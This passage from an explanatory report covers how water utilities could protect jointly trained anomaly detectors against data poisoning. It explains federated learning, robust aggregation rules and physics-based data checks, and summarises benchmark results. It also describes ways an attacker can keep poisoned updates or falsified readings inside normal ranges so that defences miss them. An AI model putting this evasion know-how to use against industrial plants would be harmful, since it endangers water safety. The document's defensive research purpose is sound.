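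*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. However, the guarantee only means that poisoning does not change the answer, not that the answer is right. If detectors trained on clean data would miss an attack, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer too.

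The water company would also have to set each detector's alarm threshold using only that detector's own group, because a poisoned row in a shared threshold calculation could influence every vote. Detectors that read sequences have a similar problem, since one false reading can appear in 30 overlapping sequences and so affect several models.

A practical version could give each detector one whole day of data. The company would train 30 detectors on 1,440 rows each, and any number of bad rows within one day would affect only one vote. The clock error would then be almost harmless. If all 30 detectors raised an alarm and the company treated a tie as an alarm, the alarm would stand even if 15 days were corrupted. But a detector trained only on a quiet Sunday might raise false alarms on Monday. The intruder in the May case also altered 28 of the 30 days, far more than even a unanimous vote could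 withstand.

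## Federated training between operators and its defences against poisoning

If an intruder controls a plant's historian for a month, the operator has few clean records left to train on. Other plants have records too, but these reveal how each plant runs, and few companies would hand them to a competitor. Federated learning lets operators train a shared model while keeping their data on site. Each operator trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes, called an update, to a coordinator that combines them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for mobile phones, whose data is often private or too large to upload.

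### How a round of training works

The coordinator sends every member the current model. Each member trains it for a short time on local data and returns an update, and the coordinator adds the weighted average of the updates to the old model:

new model = old model + (*n*₁/*N*) × *Δ*₁ + (*n*₂/*N*) × *Δ*₂ + …

Here *Δ*₁ is the first member's update, *n*₁ is the number of records it trained on, and *N* is the total for all members. The coordinator then sends out the new model and the next round begins.

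When operators jointly train a detector on normal data alone, it learns from every member's data what normal operation looks like. A plant that has never been through a drought could benefit from one that has, and raise fewer false alarms in its first dry summer. This training doesn't teach the detector what attacks look like, so a member that had suffered an attack would still have to describe it to the others in a report.

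The members also need models with the same inputs. A detector built for 44 signals can't use an update from a plant that measures 60. Federated training is therefore easiest between sites of the same design, such as several small treatment works that one company bought from the same builder.

### One bad member among ten

Suppose ten plants with equal amounts of data train a model together. The model has thousands of adjustable numbers, and the arithmetic is the same for each. For one of them, nine plants send an update of 1.0 and the tenth, which an attacker controls, sends 11.0.

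| Rule | What the coordinator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds the ten updates and divides by ten | 2.0 |
| Median | Takes the middle of the sorted updates | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and the lowest, then averages the other eight | 1.0 |
| Krum | Uses the single update that lies closest to its neighbours | 1.0 |

Averaging the members' updates lets the attacker choose the result. To make the mean 5.0, he sends 41.0. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) cites earlier work showing that one such member can corrupt the whole training process if there is no defence. Researchers call a member that may send anything "Byzantine", and rules that limit its influence "robust aggregation".

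The median stays at 1.0 even if the attacker controls four of the ten plants, while the trimmed mean in the table withstands only one compromised plant. If two plants sent 11.0, one of those values would remain after trimming and the result would be 2.25, so the coordinator has to decide in advance how many values to drop.

Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its nearest *n* − *f* − 2 neighbours, where *n* is the number of members and *f* is the number of suspected attackers. Here, that means seven neighbours. An honest plant scores 0 because at least seven others sent the same value. The attacker scores 7 × 10² = 700. Krum then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the other nine, including eight honest ones.

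An intruder who falsifies readings in the historian has less control over the update than one who controls the training software. He can't pick the number 11.0 directly, because the plant's own computer calculates the update from the false readings. The update will often be of ordinary size, which makes it harder to spot.

### When an honest plant looks like an attacker

Now suppose nobody is attacking. Nine plants treat river water and the tenth removes salt from seawater, so its honest update is 11.0. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 1.0, as before. The shared detector learns nothing from the tenth plant and will probably raise false alarms there. The coordinator receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it can't tell an unusual process from an attack.

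Differences between plants also help a real attacker. If seven honest plants all send 1.0, three dishonest ones can't move the median. If the seven instead send 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, their average is still 1.0, but three attackers who each send 1.6 move the median to 1.3. None of the three looks unusual, because an honest plant also sent 1.6.

One remedy is bucketing, in which the coordinator shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the averages. Another is nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with those most like it. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that both can improve the usual rules but take more computing and can reduce the share of attackers that a rule withstands. For example, if ten plants are grouped into five pairs, three attackers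 could spoil three of the five averages, a majority.

### FLPoison, a benchmark of 17 defences

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a benchmark called FLPoison and ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. They tested each pairing on two image collections, with two training methods and two levels of difference between members' data, for a total of 2,040 settings. To vary the data, they gave each member a different mix of image classes, so one might train mostly on threes and sevens and another mostly on eights.

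The table shows results for handwritten digits when members sent an update after every short training step. The accuracy is an average over attacks that tamper with the updates themselves.

| Rule | Similar members | Dissimilar members |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

For members with dissimilar data, the trimmed mean and Krum did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. Dissimilarity alone doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, because without an attack the average across the defences was 96.9 per cent on similar data and 93.7 per cent on dissimilar data. Bucketing, which is meant for dissimilar data, had the lowest score in the second column, at 26.4 per cent.

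Krum was poor against tampered updates, but it was more effective than the mean against backdoors and other attacks through the training data. With similar members, these attacks succeeded 77.7 per cent of the time under the mean and 11.7 per cent under Krum. With dissimilar members, they succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time under the mean and 39.0 per cent under Krum.

FLTrust did well because its coordinator trains on a small clean dataset of its own and gives more weight to members' updates that point in a similar direction to the result. In the benchmark, the clean data resembled the members' data. A coordinator for ten water companies would need clean readings that represent all ten, and readings from one river plant might lead it to reject the seawater plant's updates again.

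Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defences exist for federations with dissimilar members. Their evidence is convincing for images, but the exact losses won't apply to industrial plants, which differ in their pumps, flows and control settings rather than in their mix of labelled classes.

An older study, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), found federated learning highly robust in practice, even with simple defences that need little computation. It studied attacks meant to worsen a model's overall performance and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, assumed a small number of malicious members. That assumption may be reasonable for phones, since an attacker would have to compromise 100,000 of them to control a tenth of a million. In a group of ten water companies, the attacker would need to compromise only one to control the same share.

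### Small groups and large members

Federations of operators would probably be small, and hospitals are the closest comparison. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, divided among four or six real hospitals, regions or centres. The paper is a single-author preprint, but it covers 54,214 training runs and checks its baseline against published results.

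Some aggregation rules don't work with so few members. Krum needs at least 2*f* + 3 members to withstand *f* attackers, so a group of four can't use it, a group of six can withstand only one attacker, and a group of ten can withstand three.

Weighting updates by data size can also give one member control of the model. In a collection of skin images, one centre held 53.4 per cent of the training data. A weighted median always equals the update of a member with more than half the weight, so this centre alone determined the model. When it attacked, accuracy fell to about 12 per cent, close to guessing. A regional water company that trained a model with nine village systems could have the same control.

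Honest but unusual members lost influence, as in the seawater example. With four hospitals' heart data, the unweighted median gave the smallest hospital about half of its equal share. In the skin images, the largest centre was the unusual one and got about half of its share. The protection also lowered scores when nobody attacked. Krum scored 23.2 per cent on the skin images, against 49.6 per cent for the unweighted mean.

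A defence can make a subtle attack more damaging. One attacker in the heart group kept its false updates within the normal spread of the honest ones. This hardly changed accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but lowered it by 9.5 percentage points when the median was used as a defence.

Malkani also asked how much of the damage comes from losing an attacker's honest data. When the hospital with 41 per cent of the heart data attacked, accuracy with median aggregation fell by almost 19 points. It fell just as much in a run that left this hospital out. The median had blocked the attack, and accuracy fell because the remaining hospitals had too little data. Without that comparison, a group might discard a defence that works.

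Centred clipping, which shrinks distant updates instead of rejecting them, was the best compromise. It barely reduced performance when every member was honest. When the largest member attacked, it limited the loss to at most 2.9 points on two datasets, but to only 8.7 points on the third.

### A test on water data

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained an autoencoder on the SWaT water-treatment recordings across ten members, three of them malicious. The malicious members inserted recorded attacks into a quarter of their rows and labelled those rows as normal, so that the shared detector would learn to ignore the attacks.

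The table gives the average loss in targeted recall, which is the share of rows caught from the attacks the poisoner wanted to hide. The average includes only runs in which plain poisoning lowered targeted recall by at least one point, so it overstates the typical loss.

| Rule | Malicious updates let in | Targeted recall lost | Runs counted, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 11.7 points | 11 |
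| Median | 100% | 6.2 points | 13 |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 7.0 points | 13 |
| FLTrust | 22% | 2.2 points | 5 |
| Krum | 0% | 8.4 points | 3 |

Krum accepted no poisoned updates but still lost 8.4 points. The researchers attribute the loss to Krum using only one member's update per round instead of all seven honest ones.

A group that checked only the F1 score would have accepted the poisoned detector. Over all 20 runs with the mean, F1 was 0.771 without the malicious members and 0.773 with them, while targeted recall fell from 0.198 to 0.133. The clean detector was also weak, missing about 80 per cent of the targeted rows.

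The ten "plants" were consecutive slices of one testbed's record, each about six and a half hours long. The results therefore provide little evidence about dissimilar plants, and they don't show that joining other operators improves a detector. Ten honest slices gave the same F1 score as seven.

Nijsse and colleagues also tested a defence that checks each member's data before training instead of examining the member's update. Their software learns simple physical rules from clean records, for example that a running pump produces flow and that a tank's level changes with its inflow and outflow. If more than 1 per cent of the rows in a member's training batch break a rule, the coordinator excludes that member from the round.

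The check rejected none of the 25 honest slices from three water datasets. With nine physical rules on SWaT, it removed 78 per cent of the damage from replayed attacks, averaged over five aggregation rules, even when the attacker knew the physical rules and adjusted the data to fit them. However, the researchers chose these nine rules after a stricter set of five had missed a ten-hour attack, so the result partly reflects attacks they had already seen.

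Protection also depends on which flows are metered. The nine rules could detect 20 of SWaT's 35 attacks, but on the WADI distribution testbed, which has no consumer meters, seven rules detected only 3 of 14. The study did not include a slow shift like that in the constructed May attack. Its closest test raised flows by 30 per cent, and the check detected every such batch on SWaT. The May intruder's largest change was 5.6 per cent, which might stay within the tolerance.

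Members could prove that sampled rows of their data satisfy the rules without showing anyone the readings. In a prototype, a plant commits to a batch of 1,024 rows, the coordinator picks 32 at random, and the plant produces a cryptographic proof that those rows satisfy the rules. Producing the proof takes 12 seconds, and verifying it takes less than one. The prototype does not yet prove that the plant trained on that batch, so a dishonest member could submit good data for the check and train on bad data. The coordinator still needs a robust aggregation rule, because the check can't detect a member that trains on honest data and then alters its update.

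### Has anyone done this in production?

Companies have used federated learning on phones for years, as Google does for its keyboard. Training between organisations is less common. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on it and found that adoption "remains limited". Eleven worked on production systems and ten on trials. Their fields were healthcare, finance, machine-learning research or a mixture, and none is listed under water, energy or manufacturing.

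Government laboratories have gone further. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes one language model trained across three US nuclear-security laboratories and another fine-tuned across four Department of Energy supercomputers. These sites have large technical staffs and a common parent organisation, unlike a group of town water companies. It is unclear whether plant operators have run a jointly trained detector in production. Nijsse and colleagues used testbeds and a simulation, and left tests on live plants to future work.

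Operators new to federated training also have few examples to copy, which *FL-APU* (Stricker, 2025) calls a significant challenge. The paper proposes a software design for groups of companies. The design records the members' decisions and each training run, which would help a group trace a bad model back to the round that produced it.

### Who would coordinate, and on what terms

The most realistic start is probably for a company with several similar plants to coordinate its own federation. The company would need no contract with competitors, and its engineers could inspect the records of any site that sent an unusual update.

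A detector vendor already has staff who understand the model and software at every customer's plant. But an intruder at the vendor could send a poisoned model to every plant at once, and customers might worry about what the vendor learns from their updates. WaterISAC has its members' trust, but running a training service is very different from passing on warnings and would need specialists.

Any coordinator faces a conflict between privacy and security. Cryptographic methods can hide individual updates and reveal only their sum, but then the coordinator can't compare the updates to find suspicious ones.

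According to Kuo and colleagues, organisations have to settle questions of trust, legal contracts, fair contributions and evaluation before they can train together. For water companies, the agreement should cover at least these points:

- **Data.** Members need the same signals, units and recording interval. Similar amounts of data from each member, which one interviewee's group requires, would also stop a large company from controlling a weighted median.
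- **The rule.** Members should decide how many attackers it must withstand and test it on their own data first. *ByzFL* (2025) describes software that runs such tests from one settings file, including the number of members, how much their data differs and which attacks to try.
- **Rejected updates.** A plant whose updates the coordinator keeps discarding should hear about it. It may have an intruder, or it may simply need its own detector.
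- **Tests at each site.** Every member should replay its own simulated attacks against each new shared model, because an average for the whole group could hide a failure at one plant.
- **Incidents.** A member that finds false readings in its historian should tell the coordinator at once. If the coordinator has kept the starting model and every round's updates, it can identify the affected versions, go back to an earlier one and train again without that member.

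After the May attack, the water company could restore its own readings from a backup in a day, but by then nine other plants might be running a detector that had learned from the false readings.
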